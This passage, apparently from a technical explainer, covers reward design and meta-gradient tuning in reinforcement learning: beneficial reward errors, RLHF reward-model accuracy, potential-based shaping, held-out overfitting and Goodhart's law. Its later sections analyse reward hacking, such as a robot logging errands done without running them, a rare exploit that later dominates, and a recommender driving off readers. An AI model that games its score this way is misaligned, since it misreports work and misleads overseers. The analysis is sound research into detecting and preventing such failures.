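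Under the true rewards, the average reward is 0.676. The best output's reward exceeds this average by more than the mediocre output's does, but the mediocre output is 92 times as likely, so its logit rises about 35 times as fast. The probability of the best output falls to roughly 0.1% before it starts to recover. By then the policy nearly always produces the mediocre output, whose reward is therefore close to the average, and the best output is very rare, so the policy barely changes. It takes about 5,000 units of training time (step size multiplied by the number of updates) before the policy produces the best output half the time. With the false reward of −1 for the mediocre output, it takes about 30.

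Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If $p$ is the initial probability of the best output, training on the true rewards takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the altered rewards takes at most a constant times $p^{-1}$. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but the ratio grows very slowly. For the rewards in this example, the proof also applies only when $p$ is below about one in a million. The theorem therefore shows that the effect exists, but the experiments are better evidence of its size.

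Whether outputs share parameters also matters. If making the mediocre output more likely makes the best one less likely, the delay gets worse, and the policy may never reach the best output. If the two are similar, learning the mediocre output brings the policy closer to the best one, and a middling reward may be necessary. This is the usual argument for partial credit, and the theorem doesn't contradict it.

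A one-step meta-gradient would not produce the beneficial error. In the example, with all learned rewards starting at zero and an inner step size of 1, the meta-gradient is 0.016 for the mediocre output, −0.001 for the best and −0.015 for the bad one. The outer update would therefore raise the reward of the mediocre output, which causes the stall, and slightly lower that of the best output. The one-step method amounts to gradient ascent on the score with a rescaled gradient, so it runs into the same stall. Only a derivative that covers enough updates to include the escape from the stall could favour a low reward for the mediocre output.

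### Accuracy as a guide to reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model trains on the outputs of a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model gives the preferred response the highest reward. This measure treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses get less than the language model's average reward on that prompt, since such responses shouldn't become more likely.

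To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pair, and measured how much each language model improved. Another reward model, not used in training, served as the ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the improvement.

| Language model | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
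| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The harm-aware version clearly did better on the two Llama models. On Qwen the two measures were almost identical because the correction rarely applied, and on OLMo both correlations were slightly in the wrong direction. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so even the larger differences are uncertain. A second refinement, which gave less weight to improbable responses, did not consistently help. Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models reliably is still an open problem.

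The individual results are stronger evidence than the correlations that a reward model's value as a training signal depends on the policy that learns from it, which its accuracy does not take into account. One small reward model from the InternLM family ranked responses correctly 82.8% of the time, sixth best of the 13, and gave OLMo the largest improvement of any reward model. It also lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 1.945, while every other reward model raised that score by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the resulting Llama to the untrained one in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The least accurate reward model, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, produced the second-largest improvement in both OLMo and the larger Llama.

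### Partial credit

The same reasoning applies to rewards that a program can check. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two extra instructions, such as starting a response with a verb or putting each word on a new line. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially followed one instruction far more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. When it began by following the two about equally often, both kinds of reward tended to work.

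However, all-or-nothing rewards succeeded in only about half the runs in the uneven case. In the other runs, the model learned neither instruction, presumably because it hardly ever followed both by chance. For some other uneven pairs, partial credit taught both instructions and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues mention related work that got better results by starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later. A meta-gradient could in principle learn to change the reward this way during training, although a one-step derivative may not capture effects far enough ahead to produce the switch.

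### Inaccurate compared with what

In all these results, whether an error is harmful or beneficial depends on the ground truth reward. Shang and colleagues prove the second harmful case by swapping the proxy and the ground truth in the theorem on beneficial errors. For example, suppose two reward functions differ only on one output, which is worth 0.8 under one and −1 under the other. Training on −1 is a helpful error if the output is really worth 0.8, while training on 0.8 is a harmful error if it is really worth −1. The two functions disagree in the same way in both cases, so comparing them alone can't show whether the error is helpful or harmful.

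An inaccurate training signal can therefore help, but the score used to judge whether it helps must be accurate. If the score is 0.8 for an output that should get −1, the outer update will tune the training signal to encourage that output whenever this raises the score, and no later step will correct the error.

Deliberately inaccurate scores sometimes work well for tuning. On Atari games, Zheng and colleagues tuned with clipped points and Xu and colleagues with discounted ones, but both judged the outcome by the full game score. A quantity can safely be inaccurate as long as its effects are checked against something more accurate, but the final score has no such check.

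### Potential-based shaping

There is one kind of added reward that needs no checking of this sort, at least in theory. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

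$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Added up over an episode with the usual discounting, almost everything cancels. The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, or if the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy gets the same bonus from the same starting state, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

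Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with $\gamma=0.9$. It can walk to the goal or pace forever between the squares at distances 2 and 1. A naive designer might add a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal. The alternative is to define the added reward using a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal.

| | Task reward only | Plus 1 per step closer | Plus potential-based reward |
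|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Pace back and forth | 0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

With the naive bonus, pacing is the better policy. Bahrpeyma's survey of reward shaping describes a real case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles to collect its reward for progress. Ng and colleagues traced several such well-known bugs to rewards without the potential-based form. In the pacing example, a bonus with that form gives the agent 1.1 for a step closer and subtracts 0.8 for a step back, and both policies gain exactly 2.

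They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of addition is safe in every environment, although others may be safe given further assumptions about a particular environment.

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of the episode is easy to overlook. If the goal in the example had a potential of −1.5, walking to it would be worth only about 1.7, and pacing would again be worth more. Bahrpeyma points out that an agent that learns its potential won't meet this requirement automatically, so the designer has to impose it.

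The guarantee covers the best policy, not the speed of learning or the policy that a limited agent reaches. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for one simple type of learner, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. The learner therefore starts with a good guess if the potential is good, but needs time to unlearn a bad one. The survey cites experiments in which potential-based shaping substantially reduced performance.

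### Why learned rewards carry no such guarantee

LIRPG's reward function can assign any reward to any state and action, so it generally lacks the potential-based form. The best policy for the combined reward may then differ from the best policy for the task. Bahrpeyma places LIRPG among the methods that tune a reward using measured performance, without proof that they preserve the best policy.

The continuing outer update protects the agent instead, because it can reduce a learned reward once that reward starts to lower the score. The agent loses this protection when tuning stops. In the trash-delivery task, for example, freezing the beginner's reward would have discouraged the agent from going back for more trash.

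The survey compares 21 entries for methods that add a changing reward to the task reward. Six provably preserve the best policy, and all six derive their reward from the agent's experience, for example from its current value estimates. Another six adjust the reward according to measured performance, and none of them provably preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma describes this as a pattern in the selected papers, which did not come from a systematic search, and not as evidence that a method can't do both. A potential can change during training and still preserve the best policy if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

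For a policy-gradient agent, there is a further reason why the two rarely go together. If the learned reward must have the potential-based form, then by the same cancellation it changes the return from step $t$ onwards by exactly $-\Phi(s_t)$. This amount doesn't depend on the action, so the change doesn't affect the average policy gradient (subtracting such an amount is the standard way to reduce noise). With exact averages, the inner update would be the same for every potential, so the meta-gradient would be zero. A potential could still help by making the updates less noisy, or in an agent that bootstraps. LIRPG's reward can redirect an update because it isn't restricted to this form, but that also allows it to change which policy is best.

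Zheng and colleagues want that freedom because a limited agent such as the bird may do better with a reward that changes the theoretical optimum.

The proofs can also contain errors. A method from 2015 turned arbitrary advice into a potential while the agent learned, and its designers claimed that it preserved the best policy. According to the survey, other researchers showed in 2020 that it could change the best policy, and that correcting the mistake removed much of the method's benefit in their tests.

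Even a valid guarantee of this kind covers only the gap between the training signal and the score. Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that is best for the task reward, even if that policy is best only because the task reward is wrong. RLHF has no separate task reward whose best policy could be preserved, only the one that the reward model estimates from people's choices.

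## Overfitting the held-out score

A score can misdirect the outer update even when it measures exactly what the designer wants, because the designer has to estimate it from a limited number of matches, environments or test problems. Any such sample suits some policies better than others. If the ghosts in 20 PacMan matches happen to spend most of their time on the left of the maze, a policy that keeps to the right will score above its true average.

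Held-out data are the episodes, environments or examples that the inner updates don't use. They give an unbiased estimate of a policy's score only if the policy doesn't depend on them. The outer update makes the policy depend on them, because it adjusts the training reward to raise the held-out score and the policy then trains on the adjusted reward. After many rounds, the policy can fit peculiarities of the held-out data, even though the inner updates never used them.

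### The best of 1,000 equal rewards

Suppose a designer compares 1,000 rewards that all produce policies with a true score of 50. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 1,000 such errors is 3.24 standard errors on average, or about 6.5 points, so the winning reward's policy will appear to score about 56.5 but will average 50 on new matches.

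| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the winner | With four times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Selection is still worthwhile when the rewards differ in true score. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner among 1,000 rewards has a measured score of about 59.2 on average and a true score of about 54.6. The designer gains 4.6 points, but half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Measuring the winner again on fresh data removes the bias, because the choice didn't depend on those data. By the same arithmetic, LIRPG's search over 24 settings per Atari game would overstate its score by about 1.9 standard errors if all the settings were equally good.

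*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example from MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle worlds. The reward had twelve adjustable numbers that set how much the agent earned for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing things. One search drew 120 rewards at random. The other tried 120 with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly moves it towards those that scored best. Each candidate's score was the agent's average success rate during training, over two tasks with three runs each. Metoyer then retrained agents with the top three rewards from each search, using ten new random seeds per task.

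| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist, but on fresh seeds the order reversed. Selection can explain why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell but not why the random-search finalists' scores rose. Metoyer notes that the two sets of seeds may have differed in difficulty.

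The score fell by about as much as selection would produce. A score from three runs per task has a standard error of roughly 0.06, judging by how much one finalist's results varied in a later evaluation. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 120 equally good candidates would score about 0.15 too high. CMA-ES probably produced candidates closer in quality than random search did, because its later candidates were all variations on earlier winners.

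From each search, Metoyer chose the finalist that scored best on fresh seeds, which was a second round of selection, and then tested both winners with 20 more seeds. The random-search winner's score fell from 0.632 to 0.581, while the CMA-ES winner's stayed almost the same, at 0.593. On a third task that was not used in the search, the CMA-ES winner scored 0.457 and the random-search winner 0.298, compared with 0.004 for agents trained on the task reward alone. Both rewards were useful, even though the search had overestimated one of them.

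### Fitting noise by gradient

A meta-gradient can overfit without anyone comparing candidates. Let $\hat J(\eta)$ be the score on a fixed validation set after training with reward parameters $\eta$. It equals the true score plus an error that depends on which cases the set contains:

$$\hat J(\eta)=J(\eta)+e(\eta),\qquad \nabla_\eta\hat J=\nabla_\eta J+\nabla_\eta e$$

Because the set is fixed, $e$ is the same function in every round. As the reward improves, $\nabla_\eta J$ shrinks towards zero, but $\nabla_\eta e$ need not. Later outer updates may therefore mainly raise the error.

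Suppose a reward has $d$ parameters, none of which affects the true score. Each parameter affects the score on individual validation cases, and by chance those effects don't quite cancel. Moving one parameter by one unit changes the measured score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. A step of length one along the gradient then raises the measured score by the length of the gradient, about $2\sqrt d$, and leaves the true score unchanged. With 12 parameters the increase is about 6.8 points, slightly more than the overestimate for the best of 1,000 candidates. With 1,000 parameters it is about 63 points.

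The gradient overfits the held-out score much more efficiently than a search does because it points directly towards changes that noise makes look good, whereas a search finds them only by chance. For a search over $k$ independent candidates, the overestimate grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

In practice the effect is smaller, since scores have an upper limit and many reward parameters have overlapping effects. The example still shows why using fewer reward parameters helps, although a simpler reward may be unable to express the improvement the designer wants. Tuning many parameters can still work. Driss and colleagues tuned over 150,000 weights on 6,796 comparisons, and the weights also lowered the loss on separate comparisons.

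### Fresh matches, stored matches and fixed validation sets

If every outer update uses a new match, the error $e$ changes each time and its gradients largely cancel. In the example, 100 steps of length one in the same direction move the parameters by 100 units, while 100 steps in unrelated random directions move them by only about 10. Rajendran and colleagues had this protection in their trash-delivery corridor because they scored each practice update on the next match. Individual updates were still noisy, but the chance events of one match couldn't affect the score of more than one update. LIRPG also plays a new episode every round, so the errors from reusing data within a round don't build up in the same way.

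The stored matches that Rajendran and colleagues used for their video games are a compromise, because each match can influence many updates before a newer one replaces it. A larger store would reduce the sampling error but contain more matches from old policies, for which the importance-sampling correction is less accurate.

The agent has to play the next match anyway, so its score can be used to check the estimate from the stored matches. If the estimate is repeatedly higher than the score the agent then achieves, the practice reward has probably overfit to the stored matches, or the correction for older policies has failed.

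A fixed validation set has the same error throughout training. Designers accept this when new cases are expensive, for example when people have to write and check each problem. *AMFT* can overfit its validation set less than a reward network could, because it tunes only one weight at a time on that set.

If an algorithm tunes a reward on the same 25 environments throughout, fresh episodes will average out the randomness within each environment, but not the randomness in which 25 environments were chosen.

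### Evolutionary reward shaping

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this design and measured the result on environments not used in training or tuning. Its method, GERS, is for cases where the owner of an environment will report how well a policy did but won't share the states and actions. For example, a company may let an outside security team test a program on its network but keep the logs private. Without the states and actions, GERS can't compute a policy gradient for the score, so it uses CMA-ES, which needs only the score.

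The researchers tested GERS on four simulated robots: a pendulum on a cart, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The policy trained in one environment with standard physics. For the 25 validation environments and 100 test environments, they multiplied two physical properties by factors between 0.1 and 3. These were mass and gravity for the pendulum, and mass and floor friction for the other robots.

PPO first trains a policy on the ordinary task reward for 30 million steps. GERS then adds a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the current state and action, and tunes the weights over as many as 100 generations:

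1. CMA-ES proposes 60 sets of weights.
2. For each set, PPO trains a copy of the current policy for 81,920 steps in the training environment.
3. Each new policy plays four episodes in every validation environment, and its average task return becomes the score for that set of weights.
4. CMA-ES updates its distribution, and the policy with the highest score becomes the starting point for the next generation.

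The full procedure requires 6,000 short training runs, or about 490 million steps. One baseline was the policy from the first 30 million steps. The other used domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many versions of an environment so that it learns to cope with variation. It trained for 50 million steps on all 26 training and validation environments, with full access to what happened in them. The table gives average test returns and standard deviations over five trials.

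| Task | PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO on every task. It did better than domain randomisation on two tasks and worse on the other two, although it received only scores from the validation environments. But it used about ten times as many training steps.

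Usaratniwart and colleagues plotted the training and validation scores without giving numbers. They report that the test score rose with the validation score and that the two did not diverge. The search therefore seems to have avoided the most obvious form of overfitting, in which the validation score keeps rising after the test score has stalled. There could still be a steady gap between the two scores.

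Three features of the design limit overfitting. The learned part of the reward is a simple weighted sum. Every generation uses new starting positions, which are the same for all 60 candidates so that none has an easier test. Each generation starts from the best policy of the previous one, not the best so far, so one lucky score can't determine the rest of the search.

The evidence for the learned reward itself is weaker. GERS keeps the best of 60 policies in every generation, so some of the gain may come from selecting policies rather than from changing their reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues point out that repeating the search with an unchanged reward would separate the two effects, but they didn't run that test.

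None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but with five trials per method, none could have been. Even when all five GERS trials beat all five PPO trials, as the results on the pendulum and Hopper imply, the test gives a p-value of 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A reward can also overfit the learning algorithm used to test it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative under the algorithms and settings the designer tried, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of them.

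Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward was a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor or learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

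The rankings had little in common, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. With 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, the correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other five pairs.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each score was an average over only ten agents and many rewards may have been about equally good. Repeated tests of individual rewards are more convincing. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, the 90% interval for its average total score, out of a possible 400,000, was 86,653 to 101,922 with a discount factor of 0.8 but 4,965 to 20,234 with 0.99.

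Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 participants they could assess, they counted 15 as having overfitted, because a reward the participant had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, while the final choice scored 1,031. The criterion is fairly easy to meet, since one better result among several rejected rewards and three algorithms is enough.

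The participants' rewards also failed to generalise across layouts. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

A reward that suits only one learner isn't necessarily a mistake. The optimal reward problem is to find the best reward for a particular agent, and a meta-gradient is computed through that agent's own update. Overfitting to the algorithm becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward with another agent or uses it to compare algorithms. The lifetime rewards of Zheng and colleagues also worked for agents that used Q-learning, so this overfitting isn't inevitable.

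Later evidence supports this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods in which a language model writes a reward as a program, trains a policy on it and revises the program based on the results. The researchers tested 30 design choices, many of them from earlier methods, on nine tasks and up to three base methods. Only four clearly helped, and many of the others had small or inconclusive effects. This suggests that choices that help in one setting often don't help in another.

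They also found that a stronger learning algorithm solved several of the robot-arm tasks with almost any reasonable reward, so they used a weaker one to make differences between rewards visible.

### A holdout set for repeated use

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied how to reuse held-out data many times without overfitting. To demonstrate the danger, they generated data with 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples. They kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be 63% accurate on the holdout set.

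Each variable's average in the holdout set differed from zero by only about 0.015 standard deviations in the direction of the label. Adding 500 variables multiplies this advantage by 500, but multiplies the random variation by only $\sqrt{500}\approx22$. The total advantage is therefore about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough for 63% accuracy. A gradient-tuned reward with many parameters overfits in the same way, by combining many small chance effects.

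Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that answers the analyst's queries about the holdout set. Each query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. Thresholdout compares the averages on the training and holdout sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added to it, Thresholdout returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added. It stops answering queries once it has returned a fixed number of these noisy holdout averages.

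Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the answers are close to the true averages, even if each question depends on earlier answers. This guarantee holds even when the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, and the number of times the training average is wrong grows almost as fast as the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout set. In another experiment, where 20 variables were informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

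This only partly fits reward tuning. A fixed set of test problems can meet the requirements if the problems are independent samples and each score lies between 0 and 1. Stored matches generally can't meet them, because earlier answers influenced the policies that played those matches.

There are also practical difficulties:

- **Small improvements.** An outer update depends on small changes in the score, which Thresholdout hides when they fall below its threshold.
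- **The budget.** A policy that trains in one environment will often do much better there than elsewhere, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. The proof allows other estimates in place of the training average, but the designer would need a good one.
- **The amount of data.** With the constants in the proof, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 7 million held-out examples for each unit of the budget. Thresholdout worked with 10,000 examples in the experiments, but with settings that the proof doesn't cover.

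SparseValidate, a second algorithm from the same paper, may be more suitable. It answers only yes or no, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. A designer could tune a reward on other data and then ask whether the new policy beats the current one on the holdout set by a certain margin. With 100 questions and at most two yeses, there are about 5,000 possible histories of answers. If an ineffective reward has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a single test, its chance of passing after such a history is at most about 0.5%. But a test this strict requires a lead of about 4.75 standard errors. If the standard error is 2 points, the new policy has to be 9.5 points ahead, so the test would reject many real but smaller improvements.

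*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that also releases only yes-or-no answers. The analyst can explore one part of the data in any way, then uses the holdout set to confirm the resulting hypotheses before publication.

### A final test that never feeds back

The simplest protection is a final test set that has no influence on the reward, the policy or the choice between candidates. The set no longer meets this condition once someone acts on the result. If a designer uses it to choose between two equally good candidates, each measured with a standard error of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 1.1 points too high on average.

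*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows this principle in evaluating its own methods. The paper reports trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and stopping when one clearly beat its starting point. That configuration and a variant of it then took the top two places across 21 tasks. The two kept their places without the four development tasks, and also without all seven tasks used at any point in development.

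A final test can reveal only failures that are possible in its environments. After the search in MiniGrid, Metoyer trained new agents with the winning reward from CMA-ES and gave them an extra action that reset the quantities on which the reward depended. Agents received a reward the first time they used this action, even though it brought them no closer to finishing the task. They solved one of the original tasks in all 20 runs without the action but in only four with it, and their average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had never included this action, so testing with new seeds in the original environments could not have revealed the weakness.

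## When the measured score is not the intended goal

Chance errors average out as data accumulate, so new matches will eventually show whether a high score was due to luck. But they won't correct a scoring method that rates the wrong behaviour highly, because the same error affects every match.

In the three-action example, raising the measured score can lower the true value, meaning what the actions are worth to the designer. A, B and C keep their measured scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, but their true values are 0, 0.6 and −1. C could be an office robot marking errands as done in the log without running them. With equal starting probabilities, the policy's expected true value is −0.133. The outer step that raised the expected score from 0.533 to about 0.594 lowers the expected true value to about −0.189. A second inner update with the same learned rewards raises the score to 0.650 and lowers the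 true value to −0.256. These averages are exact, so the decline is not due to sampling error.

### An exploit that starts out rare

A designer who checked the true value at all would catch that failure in the first round. Suppose instead that the policy starts by choosing A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Meta-gradients are slow to promote rare actions, so the one for C is about 600 times smaller than the one for B. An outer step of the same size, followed by the inner update, raises the score from 0.304 to 0.408 and the true value from 0.284 to 0.389, while making C slightly less likely.

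We can see how such a case ends by training a policy directly on the score, with exact gradients and very small steps. As before, we measure training time as the step size times the number of updates.

| Training time | Score | True value | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 | over 99% |

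The policy first settles on B, the honest action, and the score and the true value stay close together for more than 1,000 time units. Around time 1,500, the true value drops from about 0.58 to below zero within roughly 150 units. The policy stays on B for so long for the same reason that Shang and colleagues give for stalls around mediocre outputs. They treat the stall as a drawback, but here it delays the harm. A one-step meta-gradient holds rare actions back even more, so a long period of honest improvement is weak evidence that the score is safe to keep optimising.

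### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. That difference can be sampling error or something permanent, such as an errand count's bias towards robots that happen to serve people with light parcels. If the goal and the difference are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of score brings half a point of the goal on average. The goal therefore still rises with the score, but this depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large differences are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the score and the goal become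 negatively correlated among the highest scores.

The rare exploit is an example of the *extremal* variant. The score equals the true value on A and B, so a study of the policy's usual behaviour would find almost perfect agreement. Optimisation then moves the policy to C, where the relationship is different, either because the score was a simplification that fitted only familiar behaviour or because the relationship itself changes in the new region. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

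In the *causal* variant, an intervention breaks the link between the score and the goal. Robots with many errands in the log may once have been the helpful ones, but a robot can add entries to the log without delivering anything. A robot that does this is also an example of the extremal variant, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different aims. For example, staff who want the robot near their desks could split one delivery into five errands. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the designer's incentive creates the problem, as in the story of a cobra bounty that led people to breed cobras. A policy trained on a flawed score resembles the cobra breeders, although whether it has aims of its own is open to interpretation.

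Playing more matches helps only with the sampling error in the first variant. Addressing the extremal variant requires evidence about behaviour that the current policy rarely shows, and addressing the causal variant requires a measure that the policy can't alter directly.

### How often the goal falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a wrong reward first helps and then hurts. They used small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, in which they could calculate policies without sampling. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, then used one as the true reward and mixtures of the two in different proportions as proxies.

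They then trained policies on each proxy under increasing pressure, for example by reducing a bonus for random behaviour. They rescaled the true return so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, and measured how far it fell from its peak to its value at full pressure. It fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy's discounted visit frequencies, one number for each pair of state and action, form a point. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and any return is a weighted sum of a point's coordinates, so it rises steadily in one direction. When the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is under 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's direction raises both returns. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and must move along it, which may lower the true return.

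With a single decision, the visit frequencies are the action probabilities. Suppose actions A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 as before, but true values of 0, 1 and 0.6. The directions of steepest ascent for the score and the true value are then about 47 degrees apart. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent on the score moves probability away from A until A has 0, B has 0.375 and C has 0.625. This raises the true value from 0.533 to 0.75. After that, the score can rise only by moving probability from B to C, which lowers the true value to 0.6 once C has all the probability.

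### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most $\theta$ (under 90 degrees), training should stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J(x_{i+1})-J(x_i)}{\lVert x_{i+1}-x_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert \bar r\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, and $\lVert\bar r\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector without the part that can't distinguish between policies. If the gain per unit is small, the policy is moving at a wide angle to the proxy, and the return under some reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy would decrease.

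In the example, the first stage gains 0.712 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.283. With a bound of 47 degrees, the threshold is 0.52, so training stops at the turn and keeps the true value of 0.75. But if the score had been right all along, stopping there would have yielded 0.85 instead of 1. Under this rule, training would continue to the end only if the bound were below about 23 degrees.

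Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same environments and found that it prevented every drop. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment, because it stops training as soon as performance on any goal within the bound might fall. They recommend it where avoiding a decline matters more than performance. If the designer's bound is too small, the rule may protect no better than ordinary training.

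The 19.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate for real scores, because designers don't draw rewards at random. In a large environment, two random rewards are nearly perpendicular, so they usually conflict. Mixing the two rewards partly addresses this by producing proxies at many distances from the goal, but the percentage still depends on the mixtures the researchers chose.

A deeper objection is that the worst failures come from a score that fits ordinary behaviour well and some other behaviour not at all, rather than from one that is slightly wrong everywhere. The rare exploit is an example. If we weight the three actions by how often the initial policy takes them, the correlation between score and true value is 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The angle is 122 degrees if all actions count equally. The theory uses the equal-weight angle, so it does account for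 failures on actions the policy rarely takes. But to supply a valid bound, the designer has to know how the score behaves on those actions, which is the information that was missing in the first place.

Parts of this theory apply to a learned training signal. If the measured score and the goal are both discounted sums of rewards for states and actions, the shape and the two directions don't depend on what the policy trains on. The inequality also compares any two policies, so a designer could apply it between rounds of outer updates. The claim that the inequality picks the best stopping point assumes that the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, which nobody has proved for a reward that changes during training.

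The path is also different. Starting from the policy that rarely chooses C, steepest ascent in the space of visit frequencies would lower the true value immediately, whereas the softmax policy improved for hundreds of units. The general prediction that the true value may start to fall still applies to the softmax policy, but the predictions about when and how often this happens do not.

### Changing the data instead of doing the task

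A score can also rise because the policy has made its own task easier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning its readers' interests or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. An ordinary learning algorithm that scores each prediction separately cannot discover the second strategy, so the incentive stays hidden. The paper shows that adding an outer loop can reveal the incentive without changing how the score is calculated.

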